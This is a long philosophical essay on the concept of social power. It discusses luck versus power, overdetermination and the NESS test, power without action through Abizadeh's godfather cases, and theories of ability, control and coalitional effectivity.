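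Collective action problems may also have political causes. Lukes and Haglund point out that American workers who try to form a union have weak legal protection against dismissal, and that employers can often prolong a dispute until the workers run out of money. Each worker may then wait for the others to act, as Dowding would say, but partly because employers and the law have made it risky to go first. Lukes and Haglund also cite President Reagan's breaking of the air traffic controllers' strike in the early 1980s. In the block of flats, we would need to know whether the tenants are merely waiting for one another or whether the landlord evicted the last tenant who complained.

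The strongest part of their case is about how power develops over time. They cite John Gaventa's study of mine-owners and miners in the Appalachians, where the owners first won open conflicts, then controlled which issues came up at all, and eventually could count on the miners' compliance without any visible conflict. An observer who arrived at the end would see the owners getting what they wanted without acting and might call them lucky, but someone who had watched from the start would say that the owners' power had produced the compliance.

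Both descriptions can be true, because they are about different periods. Suppose a new owner buys the mine after the miners have stopped resisting. She benefits from the earlier owners' exercise of power, but she did not bring about the miners' compliance. Whether she has power herself depends on whether she could overcome their resistance if it resumed, and she may have bought that capacity along with the mine. If we specify the period of a power claim, as the template for a complete claim requires, we can record all of this without deciding whether "luck" is a good name for her position.

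Dowding agrees with Lukes that power and privilege reproduce themselves, but he thinks it is still important to distinguish people who act to preserve an advantage from an advantage that persists "behind everyone's back", because stopping each would take different measures. This seems right. If an industry keeps a tax break by lobbying for it every year, limits on lobbying might end it. If the tax break survives because no party bothers to reopen the question, limits on lobbying will do nothing, and giving tax breaks an expiry date might work better. So the distinction can serve the political purposes that Lukes and Haglund fear it obstructs, provided we investigate which of the two is happening.

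Barry had disputed Dowding's treatment of capitalists, and Dowding (2003) replied to him in *Resources, power and systematic luck*. In *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, Dowding (2021) answers a later group of critics and discusses how powerlessness depends on collective action problems and how systematic luck bears on individual responsibility. The title's contrast resembles a point he makes to Boag about voters who are always in the majority. We might think of them as powerful as a group, but each has one vote and no more voting power than those who always lose.

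Since his article with Haglund, Lukes has restated his disagreement with Dowding as one about why people subject to domination seem to accept it willingly. Dowding explains this by luck, while Lukes thinks the explanation is likely to be power. Lukes objects that Dowding, at least in the strongest version of his view, recognises power only where someone can intentionally and observably mobilise resources to advance her interests. On Lukes's "three-dimensional" view, power also includes shaping what people believe and want, and people can reproduce it through inaction, without thinking, and across generations. He adds that power can be most effective when it is hardest to observe.

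He may well be right that some power is hidden in this way, but contented people can behave exactly like people whose discontent somebody has stifled. If both quiet compliance and open resistance counted as evidence of power, no observation could count against the claim. Lukes and Haglund seem to see this danger, since they say that anyone who alleges power must show it with evidence that could also refute it. That evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as what miners did in similar valleys with weaker owners, or records of what happened to the first people who complained. If the miners in those valleys were equally quiet and nobody had ever punished a complaint, we would have good reason to doubt that the owners' power explained the quiet compliance.

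### When nobody's action is decisive

Barry and Dowding both ask what would have happened if one person had acted differently. The answer can be strange when several people bring about an outcome together. In Abizadeh's example, three assassins kill a victim by pushing a car over a cliff, though any two of them could have done it. If any one of them had stood aside, the other two would still have killed the victim. By Barry's formula, each assassin's luck is therefore 1 and his decisiveness is 0. This implies that each would have got what he wanted anyway and that none made any difference, even though the victim died because they pushed the car.

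Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that the actual conditions were more than enough to produce the outcome. Abizadeh uses it to reject the view that an agent exercises power successfully only if the outcome would not have occurred without her action. He attributes this view to everyone who follows Dahl's formula.

He replaces this with a test that legal theorists and philosophers have used for causation. An action plays a part in an outcome if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions, where all the conditions in the set actually obtained. (The initials give it its usual name, the NESS test.) To apply it to the first assassin, we list what actually happened, which is that the first, second and third assassins pushed. We then look for smaller groups of these pushes that would have been enough:

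- the first and the second
- the first and the third
- the second and the third

Without the first assassin's push, the other push in the first pair isn't enough. His push is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, and he played a part in the killing. This holds even though the outcome would have occurred without him, because the test requires only that his push be necessary within some sufficient set.

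The test also gives a rough idea of degree. The first assassin's push belongs to two of the three pairs, so Abizadeh calls it a partially efficacious cause. If it had belonged to every sufficient set, the push would have been fully efficacious, because the victim would have survived without it. The test does not credit everyone present. Suppose a fourth man shouts encouragement that the others don't need. Any sufficient set that includes his shouting would still be sufficient without it, so he played no part in pushing the car over.

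A unanimous vote on Evans's committee has the same structure, since any two of the three votes are enough. When each colleague agrees with her with probability 0.9, all three vote together 81% of the time. I counted these cases as luck in the earlier table because her vote could not have changed the result, but by Abizadeh's test she also helped to bring it about. In the 18% of cases where exactly one colleague agrees, her vote belongs to the only sufficient pair and is fully efficacious. So she contributes to the outcome in 99% of votes but settles it in only 18%. "Luck" in Barry's sum therefore covers results she would have got anyway, including those she helped to bring about.

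The first assassin has power with the others, which the man shouting encouragement lacks. A full description should mention that he can't save the victim by standing aside if he has second thoughts. Someone might object that his contribution therefore isn't worth calling power, but this limit doesn't take away the power he has with the others.

Whether we need to know who is decisive or who contributed depends on why we are asking. Someone who wants to save the victim by bribery needs to know who is decisive, and will find that she must bribe two assassins because bribing one achieves nothing. To judge who is responsible for the death, we should look at who contributed, since otherwise a group could escape responsibility for anything by bringing along one more person than it needed. Abizadeh allows that not being decisive may sometimes provide an excuse. This is more plausible for a committee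 member who joins an overwhelming majority than for an assassin, but the committee member still contributed to the outcome.

The test must also exclude actions that would have produced the outcome if something else had not produced it first. Abizadeh describes an assassin who injects a victim with a fatal poison, after which a second assassin shoots the victim dead before the poison takes effect. The injection passes the test because the poison would have been enough by itself, but the bullet killed him. Abizadeh leaves open which theory of causation best excludes such actions.

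He nevertheless holds that the poisoner exercised her power successfully. She ensured that the victim would die, even though she didn't cause his death. She would have got her way if the second assassin had missed, which is evidence of what she is able to do. But the poison had no effect on when or how the victim died, so it seems clearer to say that she had the power to kill him and that the second assassin killed him.

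The same thing happens with less violent forms of power. Suppose a lobbyist writes a letter that would have persuaded a minister to drop a bill, but another lobbyist persuades him by telephone before he opens it. The letter writer tried to get the bill dropped and got what she wanted, but she had no influence on the decision. This doesn't show that she can't persuade the minister. To find out whether she can, we would need to see how he responds to one of her letters when nobody has telephoned first.

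## Deciding whether power can work without action

The lobbyist whose letter arrived too late did act, but some people get what they want without acting, because others anticipate their wishes and carry them out. Barry called such people "the passive beneficiaries of the activities of others", and distinguished them from people who exercise power. Abizadeh replies in his 2025 paper that we often recognise someone as powerful because he doesn't have to act. A gang boss whose men do what he wants before he asks seems more powerful than one who has to plead with his men, bribe them and check their work.

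Dowding could agree that the second boss is powerful, provided that he could give orders or punish his men if he had to. Abizadeh makes the stronger claim that a boss can have power that doesn't operate through anything he does and, in some cases, doesn't depend on anything he could do.

### Three tests

Abizadeh sees power as a capacity to get what one might want, so he proposes a *welcome test* for every kind of power. The test has two versions. After the event, we ask whether the agent favoured the outcome. Before the event, we ask whether the outcome would happen if she favoured it. The almsgiver who attracts a robber fails the first version, but an undercover police officer who shows her wallet to catch a known mugger passes it, because she wants him to rob her.

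The second version also covers power that its holder dislikes. John Stuart Mill deplored the rights that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he couldn't give them up unless the law changed. He still had power over her, because he would have got his way if he had wanted to.

Two further tests concern agency. An outcome passes the *intentional action test* if it comes about through something the agent intentionally does. It passes the *linkage test* if the agent's favouring the outcome helps explain the intention she acted on. Without the linkage test, a person who happened to like an accidental result of her action would count as having exercised power over it.

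An agent can pass the linkage test without intending the outcome. In an example that Abizadeh takes from Kolodny, a household god arranges things so that whenever a master tries to treat his slave badly, he treats her well, and vice versa. Until the master notices, he never gets what he wants. Once he notices, he gets his way by aiming at the opposite, trying to be kind whenever he wants her to suffer. He then passes the test because his preference explains what he does.

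An agent can exercise power without intending the effect. Abizadeh describes a film mogul who coerces actresses into sex. Women in the industry come to fear him and defer to his artistic judgement, which pleases him although he didn't set out to achieve it. Abizadeh counts this deference as an exercise of the mogul's power because his liking for it is part of a general wish to subordinate women, which also explains the coercion. The mogul's crimes eventually put him in prison too, but that wasn't an exercise of his power, because he neither intended nor favoured it.

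Officials who don't care about the results of their work are a harder case. A prime minister may act out of duty to procedure, with no preference among the possible consequences, yet she plainly exercises the power of her office. Abizadeh answers that she favours her own actions having an effect, and so indirectly favours her action together with whatever follows from it. This correctly counts her as exercising power, but what follows can include things she regrets, and it seems strained to call these welcome.

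Lukes and Haglund raise a related objection to any definition of power as getting what one wants. When a judge sentences a defendant, her personal wants are supposed to be irrelevant, so it is misleading to describe her judicial power in terms of them. Abizadeh can reply that he means preferences all things considered. A judge who pities the defendant but thinks the law requires prison favours prison on balance. The welcome test still works on this reading, but "what she wants" now includes what she thinks she ought to do.

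Power that passes all three tests is *agential*. Elicitory power has to pass only the welcome test, in both its versions. Suppose your neighbour splashes water on your parched garden. You welcome this, but you have elicited it only if her actions follow your preferences, for instance because she wants to win your favour. If she would have splashed the plants whatever you wanted, you have merely benefited. Abizadeh calls elicitory power *structural* when the agent has it because of her position in a social structure.

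### Why the henchmen comply

Abizadeh's main case is a mafia godfather whose henchmen know his aims well enough to anticipate his wishes. A police officer is building a case against him. The godfather doesn't know this, but would want the officer dead if he did. His men kill the officer without telling him. They would also have tried to carry out any other wish they thought he had, so the outcome passes the welcome test even though he did nothing.

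The case does not specify why the men comply, and Abizadeh offers several versions that do. The *vengeful* godfather's men fear that he may kill them for incompetence or disloyalty. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions, by which people adjust their behavior to how they expect a powerful person to respond.

The vengeful godfather's men fear him for what he did in the past, so a sceptic can say that his power depends on action after all. Abizadeh answers that those past actions created the situation in which he can now get his way without acting. People can also expect someone to react in a certain way when he has done nothing to create that expectation. The owner of a giant corporation may never have threatened to leave the country, but the government keeps corporate taxes low because it knows what owners in his position do when taxes rise.

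The sceptic might also suspect that the godfather has a standing intention to punish any failure. Abizadeh concedes that a godfather with such an intention exercises agential power, because he is deliberately holding back as long as his men perform. But the godfather may never have considered what he would do if his men let him down, in which case he would be disposed to take revenge without having any plan to.

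His men's belief that he would take revenge is enough to give him power over them. They would serve him just as well if he had lost the means or the nerve to punish them, as long as they hadn't found out, so his power isn't just the unused power to take revenge. His power is also precarious, because a single unpunished failure might show them the truth.

The *figurehead* godfather can't punish anyone, and his men know it. They serve him because they fear that rival gangs would destroy them all if he fell, and because they need one person's wishes to coordinate around. By Dowding's test he is lucky rather than powerful, since he apparently couldn't respond to a challenge. Yet if he came to want the officer spared, the officer would live. The officer's family would therefore be wise to plead with him, which seems a good reason to say that he has power.

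Abizadeh adds that the figurehead has no agential power to bring these outcomes about. This is harder to believe, because men who act on their guesses about his wishes would presumably also act on a wish he spoke aloud, and speaking is an intentional action. But the example doesn't need this claim. Even if he could have ordered the killing, he didn't, and his preferences still explain why it happened.

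In the case of the *old* godfather, nobody's reaction matters. His gang has wiped out its rivals, and he is bedridden and can no longer take deadly revenge. His men serve him out of habit, because they can't imagine living any other way, though they would no longer kill one another for him. A charismatic prophet can have similar power if her followers enjoy serving her and grant her wishes before she knows she has them.

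Abizadeh also describes a society in which most people notice and satisfy light-skinned people's wishes about how others treat them. A woman with darker skin buys a cream that lightens it, and people begin to treat her as she wishes. She has exercised agential power, because she acted in order to get this treatment. A second woman, who already had light skin, gets the same treatment without effort. It would be odd to say that only the first woman has power, when she spent money and effort to imitate what the second already had.

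### Ensuring an outcome without causing it

The godfather's wishes cause his men to act, even though he does nothing. A person can also act, aiming to secure an outcome, and cause nothing. Abizadeh takes a case from earlier writers in which a farmer owns a rainmaking machine that works only on days when it would otherwise stay dry. She needs rain today and intends to switch the machine on if none comes. It rains, so she leaves the machine off.

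She didn't cause today's rain, and she couldn't have, because her machine has no effect when it is raining anyway. But she had ensured that it would rain either way. Abizadeh calls this *invigilation*. Her machine is a *pre-empted cause*, like poison given to someone who is shot before it takes effect, except that the machine never starts.

Abizadeh classifies this case as agential, though it may look like another case of power without action. He compares the farmer to an assassin who doubts his rival's competence and decides to shoot the victim himself if the rival hasn't done so by three in the morning. The rival succeeds, and the assassin intentionally holds his fire, as part of a conditional plan. Neither the farmer nor the assassin could ensure that *they* would produce the result, but that is an objection only if they wanted to produce it themselves, and the farmer just wanted rain.

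Suppose that her neighbour owns the same machine and would also like rain, but is asleep and has made no plan. Both fields get wet and both machines stand idle. Only the first farmer ensured the rain, but an observer could not tell this by watching the fields on a wet day. The observer would have to find out whether she had fuelled the machine and set an alarm, or wait for a dry day. Like the first farmer, a head teacher who sits at the back of a new colleague's class, ready to step in, has power over the outcome without influencing it as long as the lesson goes well.

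One person's wish can also pre-empt another's. Suppose the godfather's son always wants what his father wants, and the men find the son easier to read. In a hurry, they kill someone because the son wants it. The father's wish didn't cause the killing, but if the son hadn't wanted it, the men would have checked what the father wanted and gone ahead anyway. Abizadeh says the father elicited the killing without causing it. The father's wish was at least a backup, unlike in the next case.

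### The small capitalist and the water supply

A man who owns a small business wants low corporate taxes so that he can maximise his profits. Hundreds of other owners would move their businesses abroad if these taxes rose, so the government keeps them low. He will stay whatever happens, because of his family. He gets the low taxes, but nothing about him helped to cause them.

Abizadeh argues that the immobile owner still has structural power. Suppose that small businesses come to depend on highly skilled workers, whom only a publicly funded education system can produce. All the owners, including the immobile one, now prefer higher corporate taxes that pay for education. The government raises taxes to keep the mobile owners, so the immobile owner again gets what he wants, even though his preference has reversed.

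Abizadeh contrasts the owner with someone who uses a clean water system that will need no maintenance in her lifetime. She always gets the clean water she wants, but if she wanted kombucha instead, the pipes would still deliver water. She benefits systematically without any power over what she gets. The argument depends on this contrast because both people are passive and content, and neither causes anything. Abizadeh thinks that only the owner has power, since only his outcomes would change with his preferences.

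Someone who prefers Barry's or Dowding's way of drawing the line can object that only one person's preference changes in the water story, while the preferences of hundreds of owners change in the tax story. If only the immobile owner's preference changes, so that he alone wants higher taxes to pay for a hospital, taxes stay low and he is no better off than the woman who wants kombucha.

This objection could also count against a *mobile* small owner. If she alone came to want higher taxes, she wouldn't get them either, since the government would still fear the others leaving. But her readiness to leave is part of what the government fears. As with the assassins who push the car, there is a group of owners just large enough to worry the government, in which her readiness to leave is necessary. There is no such group for the immobile owner. The reason to deny him power is therefore that his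 preferences contribute nothing, rather than that they aren't decisive.

Even this depends on what the government knows. If it couldn't tell which owners couldn't leave, it would fear his departure too. He would then have the same sort of power as a godfather who has secretly lost the means of revenge.

Abizadeh's best reply is that the match between the owner's preferences and the tax rate is no accident. This owner wants what the mobile owners want because he is in the same kind of business, and the government responds to what that kind of business needs. When the preferences of a cleaner in his workshop change, policy may never follow them. This difference matters if we want to know whose wishes a society tends to satisfy.

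But a match of this kind can't be enough for power. A courtier who has trained himself to want whatever the king decides would always get what he wants, however royal policy changed. Lukes and Haglund point out that people may adjust their wants to what they think feasible. If it were enough for outcomes and preferences to change together, perfectly resigned people would be among the most powerful. Abizadeh can exclude the courtier by requiring that the outcome not cause the preference. But the owner would pass this requirement even though his preference does not help cause the tax, because a change in the economy causes both his new preference and, through the mobile owners, the new tax.

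In *Capitalists rule ok?* (2002), Barry argues that any analysis that gives voters power over politicians and consumers power over producers must also give those who control capital power over government, even if nobody observes them doing anything. In *Capitalists Rule. OK?*, a rejoinder to Dowding, Barry (2003) specifies that this power is collective and says that only arbitrary limits on the concept could rule it out. For example, a bakery will stop making rye bread if all its customers give it up, even though one customer doing so won't change what it makes. Barry therefore does not support the view that capitalists as a class are merely lucky.

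Dowding's phrase "individually lucky, collectively powerful" suggests a good description of the immobile owner's position. The mobile owners together have power over the tax rate, and each contributes to that power, while he benefits because his interests match theirs. The old godfather's men, by contrast, follow his wishes in particular and would act differently if only those wishes changed. It therefore seems reasonable to accept elicitory power only if the agent's own preferences, or what others take them to be, help produce or secure the outcome.

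### What each view requires an investigator to measure

An investigator who thinks that power works only through action should compare what happens when the agent acts with what happens when he doesn't. On the day of the killing, this comparison gives the godfather no credit, because he did nothing. Somebody who accepts elicitory power has to keep him silent and vary what he wants. Dahl's subtraction can be adapted for this by putting preferences in the place of actions:

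*E* = (probability of the outcome if the agent wants it) − (probability of the outcome if the agent wants the opposite).

Suppose the old godfather's men guess his wishes correctly nine times in ten and always carry out what they guess. If he wants the officer dead, the officer dies with probability 0.9. If he wants the officer spared, the officer dies with probability 0.1. The difference, *E*, is 0.8. For the water user *E* is zero, because water arrives with certainty whatever she wants. The share of wishes satisfied doesn't reveal this contrast, and is even higher for her, since she has never been disappointed.

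The investigator must also decide whose preferences to vary. If we assume that the government always follows the small owners' shared wishes, the figures are:

| | *E* if only this person's preference changes | *E* if everyone in the same position changes too |
|---|---|---|
| Old godfather | 0.8 | 0.8 (nobody else is in his position) |
| Mobile small owner | 0 | 1 |
| Immobile small owner | 0 | 1 |
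| Water user | 0 | 0 |

On Abizadeh's view, the second column is enough for the immobile owner to count as having power. But neither column distinguishes him from the mobile owners. To tell them apart, the investigator has to find out whose departure the government fears, perhaps from its own forecasts of which firms would leave.

An experimenter can assign an AI agent opposite goals but can seldom change a person's wishes on purpose. Investigators who study people must usually look for occasions when someone's wishes changed for independent reasons. They should also record separately what the person wanted and what others thought he wanted. If the godfather secretly comes to like the officer and his men kill the officer anyway, they have misread him rather than stopped serving him. In that case, the person who tells the men what the godfather wants may have more power over the officer's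 life than the godfather does.

### Responsibility for what one did not do

One reason to restrict power to intentional action is the belief that people are responsible only for their choices and the consequences. Abizadeh thinks the way we blame people contradicts this. We resent people who enjoy others' pain, and friends who keep forgetting a special occasion, although nobody directly chooses what to enjoy or forget. He suggests that we can hold people responsible for such attitudes insofar as the attitudes respond to their own judgements about what there is reason to want. Preferences are attitudes of this kind, so the godfather may be responsible for his.

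This shows that we can blame the godfather for his murderous wishes, but an accountant with equally murderous wishes and no henchmen deserves the same blame for hers. Something must connect the godfather's wishes to the death. Abizadeh can say that those wishes, unlike the accountant's, helped to cause it.

We can also hold the godfather responsible in a more familiar way, for failing to act. Lukes and Haglund argue that this can be an exercise of power if the agent could feasibly have acted and we could hold him responsible for not doing so. The godfather didn't know about this officer, but he may well have known what his men did on his behalf, and he never told them to stop. So most of the blame we would want to assign him doesn't depend on accepting elicitory power. Accepting it matters more for the prophet the first time a follower harms someone for her sake, before she has had any chance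 to forbid it.

Abizadeh would adjust the response to the type of power. People whose preferences cause harm without any choice on their part may owe an explanation or an apology, and others may show their disapproval, but he doubts that the state should coerce them. He suspects that someone like the immobile owner, whose supposed power comes only from sharing others' preferences, shouldn't be resented, though we might still ask him to help prevent the harm. People who call the owner lucky could agree with all this. They too can ask him to support an international minimum tax because he gains from the present arrangement.

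The choice makes more difference when we judge a society as a whole. Abizadeh thinks political equality may require attention to structural power, including power that causes nothing. Such power can be widely shared and valuable. Where people reliably offer their seats to anyone in physical difficulty, everyone has the power to get a seat when they need one, without asking. If we attribute power to everyone whose wishes policy follows, we count the immobile owner along with the other owners, and the country looks more unequal than if we count only those whose departure the government fears.

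## Telling reliable control from a single success

People whose wishes nobody anticipates have to try to get what they want, so an obvious way to check their power is to ask what would happen if they tried. Philosophers call this the conditional analysis of ability. In the simple version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), someone has the ability to do a thing if and only if she would do it if she tried. A manager can get her staff to move desks, for example, if they would move when she tried to make them. (As with Dahl's man on the street corner, it must also be true that they wouldn't have done it anyway.)

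The condition is sometimes too easy to meet. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagines someone with a pathological aversion to small red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose to. A junior official might be able to stop a corrupt contract with one call to the auditor, but be too frightened to make it. A briber has nothing to fear from her, but someone writing the rules for her office should still count her power to stop the contract, because her successor may be braver.

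The condition can also be too strict. A good golfer who misses an easy putt has tried and failed, so it is false that she would have succeeded if she had tried. A defender of the analysis can restrict it to what she was in a position to do on that occasion, but it then doesn't cover her general ability to sink such putts, and claims of power are mostly about general abilities.

Anthony Kenny objects to the principle that anyone who does something is able to do it. A hopeless darts player may hit the bull's-eye once in his life, but Kenny denies that this gives him the ability to hit it. Mandelkern (2023) explains in *Chance, Ability, and Control* that the conditional analysis has the same problem. The player tried and succeeded, so on nearly any account of "if" it is true that he would hit the bull's-eye if he tried. Kenny adds that he can't spell "seize". He guesses and gets it right half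 the time, but he isn't able to spell it even on the days when he guesses right.

Not everyone accepts Kenny's verdict. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and success*, points out that after a fluky bull's-eye the player can say "I was able to hit the bullseye on that throw", and we have to agree. We are less willing to say this sort of thing before the throw. Santorio, in *Ability modals as causal modals*, observes that we may say a first-time player "can" hit the bull's-eye because beginners are sometimes lucky, but it sounds wrong to say she "is able to" for this reason. Mandelkern uses people's judgements about how probable such claims are to argue that ability doesn't require control at all.

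In ordinary English, "she was able to get the minister to sign on Tuesday" may follow from the fact that she did get him to sign. If so, it describes only her influence on Tuesday, not whether she could have got him to sign on Wednesday. A claim of power needs something more, which could be either of two things.

### Control on the occasion and availability elsewhere

Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, starts with the example of a novice who happens to solve a Rubik's cube while blindfolded and standing on one leg. In one sense the novice was able to solve it, but she isn't able to solve it in the way that someone is able to read Urdu. Kikkert thinks this second kind of ability can be robust in two ways.

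An agent has *local control* over a particular performance if she would still have succeeded had things been very slightly different. The more the situation would have to change for her to fail, the more local control she has. Local control distinguishes exercising an ability from succeeding by luck. *Global availability* concerns how many different circumstances give the agent the option of performing the act.

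A learner driver may park with full control on a quiet street, where a gust of wind or a slightly worse angle wouldn't have stopped her, yet be unable to park in most other places. She has local control with little availability. By contrast, anyone can roll a fair die almost anywhere and probably get a number below six, but no successful roll is under the roller's control.

Menge's boss, whose employees work late only when they feel generous, could be like the learner driver. Suppose that on a good evening they would have stayed however she phrased the request, and whether she asked at four o'clock or at five. She then had local control that evening, although the act is available to her on few evenings. If a ringing telephone would have spoiled their mood, she lacked control even then, and her success was like the novice's. An observer who sees them stay late can't tell which case it was,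 but could find out by varying small things on other good evenings. Asking on a bad evening would test only availability.

For the reverse case, imagine a man who asks strangers in queues to let him go ahead of them. Nearly everywhere he goes, five people in six agree. Whether a given person agrees depends on things the man can neither see nor affect, so each time he could easily have picked someone who refused. He has a widely available option with the same odds as the die, but no control over the person in front of him. If he can ask three people in turn, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is only 1 in 216, so his power to get *somebody* to give way is much more secure than his power over any one of them.

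Kikkert would still not call this control, because she requires success in *all* of the very nearest situations, not just most of them. She argues that small risks add up. Suppose an organiser needs the signatures of twenty councillors and has a 95% chance of getting each one, independently of the others. Her chance of getting all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a high success rate were enough for exercising an ability, an organiser who got all twenty would have exercised her ability twenty times, yet her overall success would be largely luck. Kikkert's own example is a translator who translates every sentence of a text correctly. She finds it unacceptable that the translator could exercise her ability on every sentence without exercising it on the text.

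Someone who prefers success rates could accept this result, since it seems true that the organiser is good at winning over councillors one at a time and was lucky to win over all twenty. Kikkert's standard avoids the oddity, but it seems harsh, because it implies that she controlled none of the signatures if each councillor could easily have refused. On either view, a 95% success rate with single councillors doesn't show that she can reliably win over the whole council, which has to be tested directly.

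Kikkert's standard also depends on which situations count as the nearest. In an example she adapts from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, Artemis shoots at a target and hits it, not knowing that Apollo has bewitched all the other targets so that arrows can't reach them. She could easily have aimed at one of those and missed. Kikkert replies that the relevant situations are those at least as normal, for the task in question, as the actual one. Artemis exercised her ability to hit targets, but not an ability to hit targets in bewitched surroundings, which she doesn't have. The same applies to a lobbyist who persuades the only member of a committee whom her rival hasn't bribed. She exercised an ability to persuade members who are open to persuasion, but it would be wrong to report that she can persuade this committee.

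### Senses of "can" that need no robustness

Wolfgang Schwarz had already argued in *Ability and possibility* (2020) that one ordinary sense of "can" requires neither robustness nor control. In his example, Maisy stands in front of a safe and doesn't know the combination. In one sense she can't open it, but in another she can, because she only has to dial 448-961-5237 and nothing prevents her from doing so. Schwarz calls the weaker sense *effective*, since she can do something that would in effect open the safe. The stronger, *transparent* sense also requires her to know what she would have to do.

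The effective sense isn't always trivial. When we say that Usain Bolt could run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, we mean that he could do something that amounted to running it in that time, which hardly anyone else could, not that he could produce that exact time at will. Schwarz adds in *Ability, control, and chance* that he can beat Magnus Carlsen at chess in this sense, since he only has to move the pieces in the right way. He suggests that ability seems to require robustness because we are thinking of the transparent sense, in which someone knows what to do and so can do it whenever she decides to.

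I think this is right about "can", but the effective sense is a poor guide to power. Suppose a prisoner's guard would open the door if the prisoner mentioned the guard's dead brother in a certain way, but the prisoner doesn't know this. In the effective sense, the prisoner can get the guard to let him out. For almost any decision, there may well be some form of words that would change it, and if so, everyone who can speak would have power over almost everyone else.

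The effective sense becomes important when an agent can keep trying. If Maisy's safe had three digits and each attempt took ten seconds, she could try all thousand combinations in under three hours. She would be able to open it, in the ordinary sense, without knowing the combination in advance. A bank that wants to know whether a caller could talk its clerks into an improper transfer should ask how many calls he can make and what he learns from each refusal. The existence of words that would persuade a clerk matters much less if he can call only once.

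Schwarz describes a machine that throws darts in directions that look random but that its internal state determines. If pressing the button now would produce a bull's-eye, he thinks Bob can hit the bull's-eye by pressing it, even though Bob would fail in nearly all similar situations. If the machine is genuinely random and Bob doesn't press the button, Schwarz is unsure, because no particular result would have followed from pressing it. He is also unsure whether a program that prints random symbols can translate *War and Peace*. If people's responses to requests are partly a matter of chance, it may be unclear whether someone can persuade them, even in the weak sense of "can".

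### Whatever the others do

Game theorists and logicians have made the demand for control exact by asking what an agent can guarantee. Let *a* be an action of the agent, let *b* be a combination of actions by everyone else, and let *f*(*a*, *b*) be the outcome. Let *X* be the set of outcomes that the claim is about. The agent has the *strong* capacity to secure *X* if

∃*a* ∀*b*: *f*(*a*, *b*) ∈ *X*,

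which means that there is an action that produces an outcome in *X* whatever the others do. She has the *weak* capacity if

∀*b* ∃*a*: *f*(*a*, *b*) ∈ *X*,

which means that for anything the others might do, she has some action that produces an outcome in *X*. The strong capacity implies the weak one, since an action that works against everything works in each case.

Social choice theorists call the strong form *alpha-effectivity*, and *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly, 1999) builds a logic for reasoning about which groups have it. The philosopher Mark Brown's logic of ability has a similar structure, requiring that the agent have an option for which the act succeeds in every situation that might result.

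This structure also explains another of Kenny's examples. Offered a pack of cards, he can pick a card that is either red or black, but he can't pick a red one on request or a black one on request. If ability were simple possibility, this couldn't happen, because any possible situation in which he picks a red or black card is either one in which he picks a red card or one in which he picks a black card. It can happen if ability is a guarantee, because any card he picks is certain to be red or black, but none is certain to be red. Similarly, the head of a department may be able to ensure that one of her two deputies leaves, by abolishing a post and letting them settle who goes, without being able to get rid of either one in particular.

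Matching pennies shows how much the strong and weak capacities differ. Two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they don't.

| | Second player shows heads | Second player shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| First player shows heads | First player wins | Second player wins |
| First player shows tails | Second player wins | First player wins |

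The first player has the weak capacity to win but not the strong one. The strong capacity requires a row that contains only wins for her, and there is none, because either choice loses if the second player shows the opposite side. The weak capacity requires at least one win for her in each column, and each column has one, because she could win by matching whichever side he shows.

The second player is in the same position, so both have the weak capacity to win a game that only one of them can win. They couldn't both have the strong capacity, because if each had an action that guaranteed winning and both took it, both would win. Having the weak capacity means that the others have no action that guarantees the opposite outcome, which is useful to know but much less than control.

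The first player's weak capacity becomes reliable only if she sees the other coin before she chooses. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies*, Newman, Gerding and colleagues (2026) developed a logic in which each claim about what a group can force includes the order in which the agents move. One of their examples has the structure of matching pennies. The agent who wants a match can't force it when everyone chooses at once, but can if she responds to the other's choice. They prove that, for the properties their logic can express, moving later is equivalent to knowing the strategies of those who move earlier.

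Information can therefore be a source of power even if it gives its holder no new actions. Suppose a smuggler takes either the coast road or the hill road each night, and a customs officer can watch only one of them. The officer has the weak capacity to catch him. If an informant tells the officer each night which road the smuggler has taken, in time for the officer to get there, the officer can catch him every night. A claim about the officer's power should mention the informant, because the officer would lose this reliable control if the informant stopped calling.

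### Why a guarantee is too much to ask

Almost nobody has strong power over what other people do. Suppose the outcome is that Ahmed resigns, and he can refuse whatever his manager does. Then none of her actions guarantees his resignation. She lacks even the weak capacity, because if he refuses outright, nothing she does can make it true that he resigned. Threats and offers don't help, because people can defy a threat or turn down an offer, even when the consequences are terrible.

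The exceptions are cases in which an agent removes the alternatives. A jailer who locks a cell guarantees that the prisoner stays in it, as long as nobody else has a key. But most jailers have colleagues with keys, and even the most feared dictator depends on guards who could all disobey him at once. A single person can guarantee little beyond her own actions if everyone else opposes her. Larger coalitions can guarantee more. According to the LessWrong post *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, when symmetrically placed players divide a fixed total of power, a coalition with a majority can guarantee itself a large share, while a smaller one can guarantee no more than a negligible share.

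We could conclude that social power hardly exists, but it seems more reasonable to conclude that a claim of power shouldn't have to hold against everything that others are physically able to do. One way to soften the demand is to limit their behaviour to some set *B*, so that the claim becomes

∃*a* ∀*b* ∈ *B*: *f*(*a*, *b*) ∈ *X*.

*Cooperative Concurrent Games* gives a reason for a limit of this kind. On the worst-case definition, a group can gain by changing its plans only if it would gain whatever the other players did, including things they would never rationally choose. If we exclude such choices, a threat can give someone power again. The manager can get Ahmed to resign if *B* contains only responses he might sensibly make, and defying her isn't one of them.

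Specifying who helps and who opposes also limits the circumstances a claim about power must cover. When we say that the committee chair can get a youth club's grant approved, we assume that Ahmed and Bell vote as they usually do and let Costa and Dunn vote however they like. She then has an action that gets the grant approved however Costa and Dunn vote. Dowding sets another limit by varying only other people's preferences, and Kikkert sets one by considering only normal situations.

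The limit alone can make someone with little power appear powerful, like the pensioner who could seize the town hall if the army helped. Testing a claim only against normal behaviour carries a milder form of this risk. Staff normally do as they are told, so an employer would appear to have complete control until the day of a strike. Whoever makes the claim should base the limit on the question that prompted it, and should set that limit before looking at how often the agent succeeds.

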